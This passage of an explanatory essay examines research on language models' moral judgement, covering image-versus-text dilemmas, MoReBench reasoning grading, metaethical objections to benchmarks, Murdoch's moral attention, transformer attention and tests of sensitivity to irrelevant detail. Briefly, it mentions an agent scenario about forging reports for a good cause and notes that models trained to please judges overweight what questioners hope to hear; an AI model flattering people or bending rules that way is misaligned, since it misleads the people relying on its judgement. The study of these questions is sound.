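Preferences about whom to save also nearly vanished in image mode. In text mode, the models preferred to save humans over animals, the young over the old, women over men and the poor over the rich. Yang and colleagues count this loss as a failure. That seems right for humans and animals, but a model that stops favouring women over men is arguably fairer. When several attributes varied together, however, the kind of character had more influence on the choice in image mode, relative to the number of lives. In the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the characters' share of the total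 influence rose from 58% in caption mode to 95% in image mode, while the share for the number of lives fell from about 22% to under 5%.

### Do pictures make models intuitive?

Yang and colleagues think that images activate "intuition-like pathways" that override the more deliberate reasoning that models use with text. They base this on dual-process theory, which distinguishes people's fast, emotional thinking from their slow, deliberate thinking. There are several reasons to doubt this explanation.

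The models had to answer with only "yes" or "no" in all three modes, so they could not write out any reasoning about text either. In caption mode, however, they first wrote a description of the scene and its dilemma. The difference between caption and image modes may therefore come from this extra step rather than from vision. A simple check would be to ask a model to describe the dilemma before it answers, with the picture still in view.

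The changes are also the opposite of what the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues explain that, under this theory, emotional scenes make people quicker to condemn harming someone, while weighing costs and benefits takes deliberation. A model with human-like intuitions should therefore have become less likely to use a person as a means. Instead, LLaMA stopped avoiding it, and LLaVA acted almost every time.

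Another possible explanation is that some models did not properly connect the printed dilemma with the question and gave a default answer. LLaVA's default may be "yes", much as some models in the tests of who does what to whom accepted nearly any sentence about an image. The researchers checked that the models could copy out the printed text, and LLaMA did so with about 99% accuracy on the dilemmas about numbers. But a model that can copy a number may not use it in a decision. Reversing the question, so that "yes" means doing nothing, would help to distinguish a change in moral judgement from a habit of agreeing.

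The researchers also suggest that pictures bypass safety training, and cite the "high refusal rate" of Gemini 2.5 Flash in text mode. But in the largest group of samples, it refused only about 1% of the time in text mode and about 0.5% in image mode, which is too little to explain the main results.

These models do show a gap between text and images, whatever its cause, and it matters for any robot or car that has to judge what it sees. But most of the models were small or old by late 2026. LLaVA-v1.6, LLaMA 3.2 and GPT-4o mini all date from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of the two Qwen models were more consistent across the three modes, which suggests that the gap may shrink as models improve.

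### The facsimile problem

Even if a model gave fitting verdicts on new combinations, in any wording and in pictures, Haas and colleagues would still worry that it might be producing a facsimile of moral reasoning. OKdiario compares such a model to a pupil who gets the right answers in an exam by copying from a neighbour. Language models have a lot of material to copy because, as the UAB Reporter explains, they have been trained on the moral questions that researchers devised for people, along with the commentary on the answers.

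The paper recommends using cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data, such as the sperm donation case, and asking about the same case in different formats. It also proposes the method May described, of changing one detail of a case at a time, such as the age of the person affected, the consequences of a mistake or how the people are related. Because norms differ between cultures, it suggests that a global effort may be needed to develop tests for particular cultures.

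Changing the details of a case is a good way to rule out luck. A model with an even chance of responding correctly to each change would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten independent changes right. Changing details is less reliable for ruling out shortcuts, because one shortcut might produce the right response to all ten. A model that excuses any lie when the word "surprise" appears would correctly excuse ten different lies about surprise parties, but it would also excuse a lie that hides a surprise eviction. The changes therefore have to differ in kind. Tests can also add irrelevant details, and researchers can look inside the model for the features it uses.

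The sperm donation case has appeared in *Nature* and in the press, with an explanation of what a good answer should mention, so both may be in future models' training data. To test models on unfamiliar cases, researchers will have to keep some secret or keep inventing new ones.

### Grading the reasoning

Another way to detect a facsimile is to grade the reasoning as well as the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with 1,000 scenarios, some about people asking for advice and others about AI systems acting on their own. In one, a research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for grading the reasoning, each weighted from −3 to +3.

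For the medicine scenario, the criteria might be worth +3 for considering the children who would lose out, +2 for suggesting that the agent consult someone, and −3 for advising it to forge a report. An answer that considers the other children and doesn't recommend forgery, but doesn't suggest consulting anyone, would score 6 out of 8, because avoiding the −3 criterion counts for 3 points. A language model decides which criteria each answer meets.

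The researchers graded the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those for weighing considerations logically. The first figure is high partly because a criterion that describes something bad counts as satisfied whenever the reasoning leaves it out, even if the reasoning is blank. Scores had almost no correlation with results on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because the smaller ones wrote out more of their steps.

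However, companies such as Google and OpenAI tend to release only a summary of this reasoning, so graders may never see some of the steps a model took. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning had one of the lowest scores, satisfying only 26.9% of the criteria for logic, but its full answers ranked first in a later comparison of 13 models on the public half of the scenarios.

That comparison comes from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), in which Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models had written ordinary answers, which aren't expected to mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' task. On 100 scenarios, lists of criteria written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89% of what was in the human lists, compared with about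 70% for the same models' ordinary answers.

They also found that many of the human-written criteria were too specific. The criteria in *MoReBench* were meant to be ones that most good answers would meet, but some required a point to be made in a particular way or combined two points. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording for the criteria that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The revisions altered 44% of the criteria, and the models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

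This is good evidence that the low scores partly reflected the wording of the test, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Language models rewrote the criteria that language models then had to meet. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test may have become too easy to distinguish good reasoning from adequate reasoning. The lists raise the same doubt, since LLaMA 3.2 3B, a far weaker model, covered 81% of the human criteria. A model may match most criteria by listing many sensible general points, without considering the case in much depth. Zhu and Lazar say that their results concern structured dilemmas, and that a model could do well on these and still fail in messier situations.

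### Is there a right answer to grade against?

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that all such scores rest on a mistake, because a benchmark for ethics is impossible. Researchers can correct wrong labels in a benchmark for recognising cats because there is a fact about whether each animal is a cat. When they label a moral verdict "correct", they assume that there are objective moral facts too, and LaCroix and Luccioni think they are rarely entitled to assume this.

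LaCroix and Luccioni object especially to testing systems with moral dilemmas. Philosophers invented trolley problems to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. A utilitarian would push the man off the footbridge to save five people, while a follower of Kant would refuse to use him as a means. These dilemmas are useful to philosophers because thoughtful people disagree about them, but that disagreement makes them poor test questions. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values, because researchers then have to say whose values they are measuring.

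This is a strong objection to treating Delphi's 92.8% as a measure of how often it is right. The figure measures how often Delphi agrees with a particular group of Americans, and its builders now describe it that way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly complain that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

The objection is weaker against tests of consistency. If a model answers that the doctor should tell the patient's wife, then gives the opposite answer because the question was reworded, at least one answer is wrong on any view that allows right answers. Even someone who thinks moral verdicts only express values would not know which values the answers expressed. But researchers need some ethical judgement to decide which changes should make no difference. This is easy to decide for the labels "(A)" and "(B)", but harder for the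 difference between doing harm and allowing it.

*MoReBench* tries to avoid the problem by accepting more than one conclusion. As a check, its designers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference, so the criteria did not obviously favour either side. They may still favour a way of reasoning shared by the experts, more than half of whom were from the United States.

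### Would people pass?

The experts' scores are surprisingly low for answers that were supposed to be high-quality. A perfect score is 1, and the experts satisfied either a little over half of the weighted criteria or about three-quarters, depending on how one reads the scoring formula. The models' answers scored between 63 and 75 out of 100 in Zhu and Lazar's comparison, so they may be ahead of the experts or slightly behind. The experts wrote only about 500 words each, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria. Zhu and Lazar conclude that nobody can say whether such scores are better or worse than human performance without a proper human comparison.

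Whether people would pass also depends on the test. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that existing tests define moral competence differently, and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and invites sceptics to try a good model on their own dilemmas. A model's individual answers may well be better, but a single conversation would not reveal a tendency to say "no", because the user asks the question only once and in one form.

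A fair comparison would give people and models the same cases under the same conditions, for example by asking people for an immediate yes or no about the pictures in the Moral Dilemma Simulation. It should also include which mistakes each makes. People know from experience that a friend may be too reluctant to act, and can allow for this when asking for advice. They are much less likely to suspect that an adviser would have given the opposite advice if they had asked whether to keep quiet instead of whether to speak.

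## What kind of attention does ethical judgement need?

Someone who asks an adviser whether to speak or keep quiet has already decided which facts matter. The question about the doctor mentions a patient, a wife and a dangerous infection, but leaves out irrelevant details such as the colour of the ward's curtains. In everyday life, nobody sorts the facts beforehand. A person on the pavement has to notice in time that a bus is coming and a child is afraid, among everything else that is true of the street.

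### Endless facts

A scene has an unlimited number of true descriptions. The adult is holding the child's left arm, the coat has four buttons, the bus is heavier than the dog, and the grip does not affect the price of bread. Checking each fact to discard the irrelevant ones would take an observer as long as thinking about all of them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the point in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out without realising that this will also bring out the bomb, which is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. When the bomb explodes, this robot has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and is still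 listing irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off. Dennett concludes that an intelligent agent must work with a small part of what it knows, "well-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration".

This is the frame problem, which began as a narrow difficulty for researchers who programmed machines in formal logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, they had to state both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could take nearly 100,000 statements. Logicians have more or less solved this version by letting a program assume that things stay the same unless there is evidence of change.

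The wider problem is how anything could work out what is relevant. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that we can't limit in advance what might be relevant. The adult's coat is irrelevant until a witness mentions that someone in the same coat tried to lure a child out of a playground that morning. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, argued that programmers couldn't solve the problem by listing the relevant features for each kind of context, because a machine would first have to recognise the context. To do that it would have to select relevant features, which would require a broader context, and so on. The icy pavement was a small example of this, since noticing the ice and understanding the danger depend on each other.

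More knowledge would not help by itself. Dennett imagines that the second robot knows the exact probability of every effect of pulling the wagon, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon and a 0.999996 probability that there will be no live elephants in the room. The robot still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others.

### The mother-in-law

The frame problem makes choosing what to attend to look like a matter of efficiency. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought it was also a moral task, because people often attend to what suits them.

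Murdoch's best-known example, which *Morality in AI* (Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak, 2025) retells, is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar, undignified, noisy and tiresomely juvenile. M behaves beautifully to D throughout, so nobody could tell what she thinks. But M is capable of self-criticism. She admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous, gay and delightfully youthful.

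Murdoch calls what M does attention, which she describes as a "just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". It takes more than looking, because M has to resist her own jealousy and the ready-made phrase "silly vulgar girl". Murdoch thinks this work goes on continuously, so most of the choosing is already over by the time someone has to choose. If M has to decide whether to trust D with a family secret, her decision will depend largely on what she has and hasn't noticed about D over the years.

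M ends up with a kinder opinion of D, but a kinder opinion is not necessarily more accurate. D might actually be vulgar, and Murdoch accepts that it is often hard to tell a real improvement in vision from self-deception. Attention must be able to end in an unfavourable verdict, or it would not help anyone see what the smiling abductor with the sweets is doing.

### Where people look

Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, argue that people's perceptual attention tends to pick out ethically relevant features, and that changing what people attend to can change their moral judgements. Psychologists can test this claim. Vance and Werner borrow an example from Lawrence Blum in which John and Joan are sitting on an underground train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. John sees her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. It is enough that the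 discomfort stands out to Joan; she does not have to see a property called "wrongness" or apply a theory.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In one experiment, people who saw words for 40 to 50 milliseconds identified moral words such as "victim" and "justice" more often than other words of similar length and frequency. But Toribio (2024) points out in *Seeing Wrongness* that the psychologists Firestone and Scholl found the same effect for words about fashion and words about transport. Any set of related words may have this advantage, because reading a word such as "doctor" makes a related word such as "nurse" easier to recognise. Toribio thinks that these results mostly reflect memory, and that a theory of moral attention must also explain what directs attention.

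The evidence that attention affects decisions is better. In an experiment on generosity, people accepted or rejected ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. When they had a second and a half to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or their partner's. They might have looked first at whatever they already cared about, so in some trials the researchers randomised which payoff people saw first, and this also affected their generosity. When people had ten seconds, where they looked first made no difference.

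A study of cheating supports Murdoch's suspicion of the self. People had to report which half of a screen contained more dots, but on some trials they earned more by naming a particular side, whether or not it was correct. On those trials they looked less at the places where dots were missing, which would have shown them the right answer. Vance and Werner count this as evidence for their view because attention affected the moral outcome. But it did so because people looked away from the relevant feature when noticing it would have cost them money. People's attention seems to be sensitive to what matters ethically without reliably being drawn to it.

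### What emotions add

In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, James Hutton (2023) accepts that such attention exists but argues that it cannot explain how people know right from wrong. Much of what matters morally cannot be seen or heard. To recognise a coded racist remark, a listener needs to know some history and how people have come to use the phrase. People can also notice an ordinary fact without reaching a moral verdict. Someone can attend closely to a victim's wince without realising that causing it was wrong, so something else has to supply the moral conclusion.

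Hutton's other argument concerns people who change their minds. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that executions could be justified if they served human progress. Then he watched one in Paris, where he saw the head separate from the body and heard it thump into the box. He concluded that no theory of progress could justify it. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads. Hutton argues that if the execution had only drawn his attention to facts he knew, he should have gone on applying his old theory to them.

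Hutton thinks that horror changed Tolstoy's mind. An emotion can present an act as wrong even to someone who believes it is right. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but feels guilty about betraying him. Emotions draw on memory and background knowledge as well as on what people see. They also direct attention, so an angry person concentrates on whoever gave the insult, and may then notice a wry smile and realise that the insult was a joke. On this view, Joan notices the woman with the bags because she is disposed to feel for her.

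The argument about Tolstoy is not conclusive. He may also have believed that killing a helpless person is cruel, but never connected that belief with progress. Attention to the execution could then have brought two of his existing beliefs into conflict. Hutton's point about the gap is harder to answer, but Vance and Werner can accept it, since they claim only that attention influences moral judgement. Emotions do not remove the need for good judgement either. Hutton acknowledges that some people learn to feel disgust at harmless sexual preferences, and their disgust will draw their attention to the wrong things.

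### Inside an attention layer

The attention layers in a transformer perform a short calculation, which differs from what M does despite the shared name. Each word, or piece of a word, enters the layer as a list of numbers. The layer multiplies this list by three tables of learned weights to produce three new lists, called the query, key and value. Roughly, a word's query determines what kind of information it takes from other words, its key determines which queries it matches, and its value is the information it passes on.

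The calculation for all the words at once is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the words' queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the match between every query and every key, which is the sum of the products of their entries. Longer lists tend to produce larger sums, so the layer divides by √d to keep one word from taking nearly all the weight too easily. The softmax turns the resulting scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

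weight of word i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose a model is given the sentence "An adult in an expensive coat sees a bus and drags the child away." In most language models, each word can use information only from itself and earlier words. To keep the example small, suppose that "drags" can use only "coat", "bus" and itself. The query for "drags" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. Each value has two entries, and we can pretend that the first stands for danger and the second for wealth.

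| Word | Key | Match with query | Match ÷ 2 | Weight | Value (danger, wealth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coat | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 4) |
| bus | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| drags | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |

The layer then adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

0.09 × (0, 4) + 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 0) ≈ (2.9, 0.4)

The model's representation of "drags" now includes a lot of information about danger and little about wealth, so later layers can treat the dragging as a response to the bus. A real layer makes many such calculations in parallel, each with its own learned weights, and adds the results to the word's existing representation.

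If training had instead produced (1, −1, 0, 0) as the query for "drags", the same formula would give "coat" a weight of 0.58 and each of the other words 0.21, and the result would be about (1.1, 2.3). The weights therefore depend on which words the model has learned to match with each other. Even a large weight on "bus" would not prove that the model treats the bus as ethically relevant, because words also get weight for reasons of grammar.

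### M and the transformer compared

Bombaerts and colleagues say that human attention and attention layers both serve to allocate limited resources flexibly. Their details are less alike than this shared function suggests.

| | Human attention | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | People can process only a small part of a scene at once | The layer compares every permitted pair of words |
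| Goals | Depends on what stands out and on what the person wants | Depends on the input and on what reduced error or earned reward in training |
| Effort | Can be hard, especially when the truth is unwelcome | The same calculation whichever word gets the weight |
| Correction | A person can look again and see differently from then on | The learned weights normally stay fixed after training |

Human attention exists largely because the brain cannot process everything. Toribio describes a theory on which stimuli compete for processing, and both their features and the person's aims influence which are processed. An attention layer can be much less selective. In a text of 1,000 words, each calculation compares about 500,000 pairs. The weights must add up to 1, so more for the bus means less for the coat, but the softmax never reduces a weight to exactly zero. The layer is like Dennett's third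 robot, which looked at everything, but computer chips can make the comparisons in a fraction of a second.

Goals direct attention in similar ways in people and language models. A person looking for a lost dog will notice different things on the street from someone looking for a bus stop. Similarly, asking a model what the adult was wearing can increase the influence of "coat" on its answer, because the words of the question produce new attention queries. But the underlying priorities come from different sources. A language model first learns to give weight to whatever helps it predict the next word. In a story about a rescue, that often includes the danger to the child, but a feature that matters ethically will get little weight if it rarely affects the wording.

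The comparison is weakest on effort. M finds it hard to look again because she is jealous, and the people in the dot experiment stood to lose money by looking carefully. Nothing in the layer's calculation corresponds to giving in to such a temptation or resisting it. However, a model that has learned to please its judges can give too much weight to signs of what the questioner hopes to hear, and this bias has similar effects. Better training could remove it without the model having to struggle with itself as M does.

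A single pass through a model also allows no second look, and running the same text again with the same settings produces the same attention weights. A model that writes out its reasoning can look again. If it writes that it may have misjudged the adult and should consider the bus again, those words become part of its input and can change what later steps attend to. This is reasonably close to M's "Let me look again", but the change usually lasts only as long as the text remains in the model's input, whereas M sees D differently the next time they meet.

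### Loving attention vectors

Bombaerts and colleagues propose building something like Murdoch's attention into transformers. They make several suggestions, the most concrete of which uses the embeddings of single words. Subtracting the embedding of "noisy" from that of "gay" gives a direction from M's old description of D to her new one. They do the same for "vulgar" and "refreshingly simple", and for M's other two changes of mind, then average the results to get a "loving attention vector", L. Adding it to the embedding of a person is supposed to represent that person as a loving observer would:

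new embedding of D = embedding of D + L

The trouble is that L is the same for everyone. If we add it to D and to another person, E, the difference between them does not change:

(D + L) − (E + L) = D − E

The vector therefore adds no information about D in particular, although Murdoch's attention is directed at an individual. The same vector would shift an abductor towards "spontaneous" just as it shifts D. Bombaerts and colleagues say that they do not want models always to speak nicely, and that the real calculation would need to be more complex. But averaging more pairs of words would still produce one vector for everybody, and the correction has to depend on evidence about the person.

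They also suggest adding small trainable modules to make queries more sensitive to vulnerability, and keys more sensitive to harm and dignity. They compare queries to becoming alert and keys to focusing. These modules would change what the model attends to, but the layer has no separate stage of alertness to improve. Only the match between a query and a key affects the attention weights, and any linear adjustment to the queries has the same effect as a suitable adjustment to the keys.

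Their most promising suggestion is to train a model on pairs of responses to the same situation, one dismissive and one attentive, and to reward the attentive one. If the attentive response were always the kinder one, the model would just learn to be kind. Developers could avoid this by including cases in which a careful look reveals something bad, such as a charming uncle whose stories are inconsistent. The model would then need to use the details to tell which reading was right. This would train careful judgement without requiring any change to the attention layers.

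The proposal is so far mostly a research plan, and Bombaerts and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no empirical validation and may be only metaphorical. Still, attention in Murdoch's sense resembles attention in a transformer in one way. Murdoch thinks that what people notice largely settles their choices before they consciously choose. In a transformer, the early layers similarly determine which information about the coat and the bus gets mixed into later layers, well before the model produces a verdict.

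### Has learning dissolved the frame problem?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that contemporary AI has sidestepped the frame problem. A model with attention layers produces plausible continuations of a situation without first listing every logically possible one and ruling most of them out. It can do this because it has learned in training which earlier words matter in which contexts.

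The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the frame problem arises for neural networks as well. Dreyfus complained that some early robots avoided the problem only because they responded to fixed features of their surroundings, whatever the context. This complaint does not apply to transformers, because the weight a word receives depends on the words around it. "Ice" can have a large influence in a sentence about a child sliding towards the kerb and almost none in a sentence about a drink.

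Transformers also suggest an answer to Dreyfus's regress. The first layer makes a rough selection using what it learned in training, without having to recognise the context first. The result provides rough information about the context, which the next layer uses to select again. Attention and understanding can therefore improve together, without either having to be complete first. Fodor's point that anything might be relevant is also less of an obstacle than it seemed, because any earlier word in the input can affect the processing of a later one, and the calculation is still manageable.

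But a model's input contains only some of the facts about a situation. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turns the frame problem into a written prompt, and anyone who writes such a prompt has to choose which facts to include. The model still has to find the right knowledge among everything it learned in training. The prompt produces activity in which some of that knowledge influences the response and the rest has little effect, whereas Dennett's robots searched through their knowledge one fact at a time.

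This explains how a network can select what is relevant without checking everything, but it does not guarantee that the network selects well. Dennett raised a similar worry about programs that used stereotyped scripts for familiar situations. He described the scripts as an attempt to "pre-solve" the problems an agent was likely to meet, and observed that they worked well until a situation departed from the script. A trained network is far more flexible than a script because it can combine what it has learned in new ways, but it still relies on past cases to select what matters in a new one.

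The sceptics are therefore right that learning provides no general test of relevance, but it doesn't follow that networks cannot determine relevance at all. People have no such test either, and they sometimes lock their keys in their cars or overlook the woman with the shopping bags. The frame problem no longer gives us much reason to think that a learned system must fail, but calling the problem "dissolved" is too strong if that means we can trust the system to notice whatever matters.

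For ethical judgement, the most worrying errors may be those common in the training text. If most of the people who wrote about women like D saw them as M first did, a model could learn to treat their accents and manners as what matters about them. It would predict the next word very well, and nothing in that training would prompt it to look again.

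## Can models pick out what matters in a cluttered case?

Murdoch's mother-in-law had to look again at D to see what mattered about her. A language model taking a typical moral test has much less looking to do, because whoever wrote the test has already chosen the facts. Most tests use vignettes, which are written cases a few sentences long. A vignette about the pavement might read:

*A man saves a girl from a speeding bus by grabbing her arm, but he bruises her. Was he wrong to hurt her?*

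A witness's account of the same minute would be messier:

*It was a bright Tuesday and the bakery had just opened. A man in an expensive coat had hold of a girl's arm. She was screaming, and one of her shoes lay in the road. A dog barked. The number 12 was late and went past very fast.*

A reader of the second account has to work out that the shoe and the number 12 matter, while the bakery, the dog and the coat do not. *Discerning What Matters* describes the editing that turns such an account into a vignette. The writer keeps the facts whose moral importance is obvious and cuts the vivid ones that have none. Loaded verbs such as "saves", "steals" or "lies" show what is at stake. The closing question shows that there is a moral problem and often offers only two answers. Readers also expect writers to mention only what is relevant, so they will assume that the bruise matters because it is mentioned.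 A model that does well on vignettes may therefore be good at weighing relevant features but not at finding them.

### Old cases and new ones

That paper reports two experiments. In the first, six language models and some members of the public read 12 vignettes from published datasets. In one, a product reviewer must decide whether to publicly criticise a gadget that might harm users or keep quiet to stay on good terms with its maker. The models and people answered five questions about each case: which features matter morally, how much each one matters, why it matters, what to do, and what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each question.

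The second experiment used 12 new cases and 586 new assessors, and professional philosophers also answered. These cases contained fewer loaded words and more clutter. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a family that wants to foster a cat. Boxes cover the floors, and the three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug the visitor. The volunteer is tall, a train goes by and dogs bark. Afterwards, the volunteer's boss says not to tell anyone else about the home. Neglect is never mentioned, and the only question is what the volunteer should do next.

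The researchers summarised the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each respondent a number β. The chance that an assessor prefers A's answer to B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The public's β is fixed at zero, so a model with a β of zero would win half its comparisons with the public's answers. These are the results for finding the relevant features, with each β converted into a chance of winning:

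| Model | Published vignettes | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No clear difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The share of comparisons in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers beat the public's fell from 53% to 41%. Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighting the features in the new cases. No model was clearly worse at explaining why its features mattered or at reaching a conclusion, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding the features.

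The human answers were better than a typical person's because the researchers chose one for each case from several, favouring full and persuasive ones. For the models, they used the first answer each one gave. They followed this procedure in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the drop by itself. But a new group of 22 people wrote the public's answers for the second experiment. If their answers were better than the first group's, every model would look worse, because each β is relative to the public. Professional philosophers did no better than these people, which may mean that the chosen answers were very good, or that the assessors could not recognise expertise.

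The experiments also differed in ways other than clutter. The published vignettes, unlike the new ones, may have been in the models' training data. Most assessors in the first group lived in North America, and most in the second lived in Britain. On average, 73% of the assessors who saw the same pair agreed on the winner, but with eight assessors per pair, random choices would produce about 64%. The experiments make it plausible that vignettes overstate models' ability, but they don't show how much of the drop is due to clutter. By the time *Discerning What Matters* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, all six models were well behind the best available.

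### A bad smell before the question

Researchers can isolate the effect of clutter by adding something irrelevant to a case and keeping the rest the same. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers left out events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties. In one set of tests, they put a text before a moral choice and joined the two with the word "Later".

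One study tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models. In easy choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them, an unpleasant text reduced Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by more than 30 percentage points on average.

Pleasant and neutral texts also reduced this model's probability, however, so part of the drop came from having any extra text. Comparing unpleasant texts with neutral ones isolates the effect of emotion. The largest average difference for any model in this comparison was a little over 10 points. GPT-4.1's judgements of other people's behaviour did not change significantly. Images had much weaker effects than texts, at most about 1.6 points in the two models tested with them.

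Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to the texts. Letting them write out their reasoning did help. In one example, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the earlier experience might have put the user in a bad mood, and considered what someone in that mood would be likely to do. If the model was predicting what the user would do, mood was relevant, and its mistake would be answering the wrong question rather than failing to see what matters.

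This explanation doesn't cover all the results. In another test, the models judged what other people had done, so the mood of the person in the text was irrelevant to the case. An unpleasant text still raised Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 points, and by more than 15 compared with a neutral text.

### A thousand cases with noise

A later paper that shares some authors with *Discerning What Matters* reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) presents MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 vignettes written by GPT-5.4. The vignettes cover the five categories of moral foundations theory, each with a good and a bad side, such as loyalty and betrayal. This gives ten single themes and 40 pairs, each of which appears in four settings, from personal relationships to dealings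 with outsiders.

Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of every case with and without noise. The three kinds of noise were an emotional text from Shaw and colleagues (pleasant, neutral or unpleasant), irrelevant details inserted into the case, and an unrelated chatbot conversation before the question.

The method relies on invariance. A model that picks out what matters should give much the same list when only irrelevant details have changed. Nobody has to decide whether the list is right, so the researchers don't need human graders or a second language model whose own moral sensitivity is in doubt. They do need some reason to think the model's answers to the clean cases are good, for which they rely on earlier comparisons with people.

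To compare two lists, the researchers used an embedding model to turn each feature into a list of 4,096 numbers. The similarity of two features a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. One of their cases shows how the comparison works. The Patel family meets every New Year to share out the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, because the same women always end up doing the unpaid work, but her father says the ritual binds the family together. The noisy version adds a ticking clock, a spoon tapping a glass and the fact that Anika is a nurse. Suppose that a model lists three features for the clean version and four for the noisy one, with these invented similarities:

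| Noisy list | Clean: relatives need care | Clean: women do the unpaid work | Clean: the ritual unites the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people depend on the family | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| The burden on women is unfair | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Anika owes her father's tradition respect | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Anika has a nurse's skills | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

We find the best match in the noisy list for each clean feature and average the scores, which gives (0.90 + 0.87 + 0.82) / 3 ≈ 0.86. Matching in the other direction also includes the nurse's skills, whose best match scores only 0.62, so the average falls to about 0.80.

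The real averages also ranged from about 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. To see what a bad score would be, Kilov and colleagues compared each model's lists for pairs of unrelated cases. These baseline scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, and every model stayed well above its own baseline with every kind of noise. A very small model, with half a billion weights, sometimes scored at or below the average baseline of 0.61, so the measure can detect failure.

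Noise significantly changed the number of features in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly split or merged the same considerations, but they acknowledge that some changes may be moral ones that their measure is too coarse to detect. In the invented example, the score is still far above the floor even though a quarter of the noisy list is a response to noise.

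### What else would pass?

Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could pass by giving generic answers. If it answered every case with "harm, fairness and duty", its lists would be identical with and without noise. The floor helps detect this, because such a model would also give identical lists for unrelated cases, raising its floor to 1. The gap between a model's score and its floor is therefore more informative than the score alone. Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 0.85, one of the higher scores, but it also had the highest floor, 0.69, so some of its stability probably comes from giving similar answers to unrelated cases.

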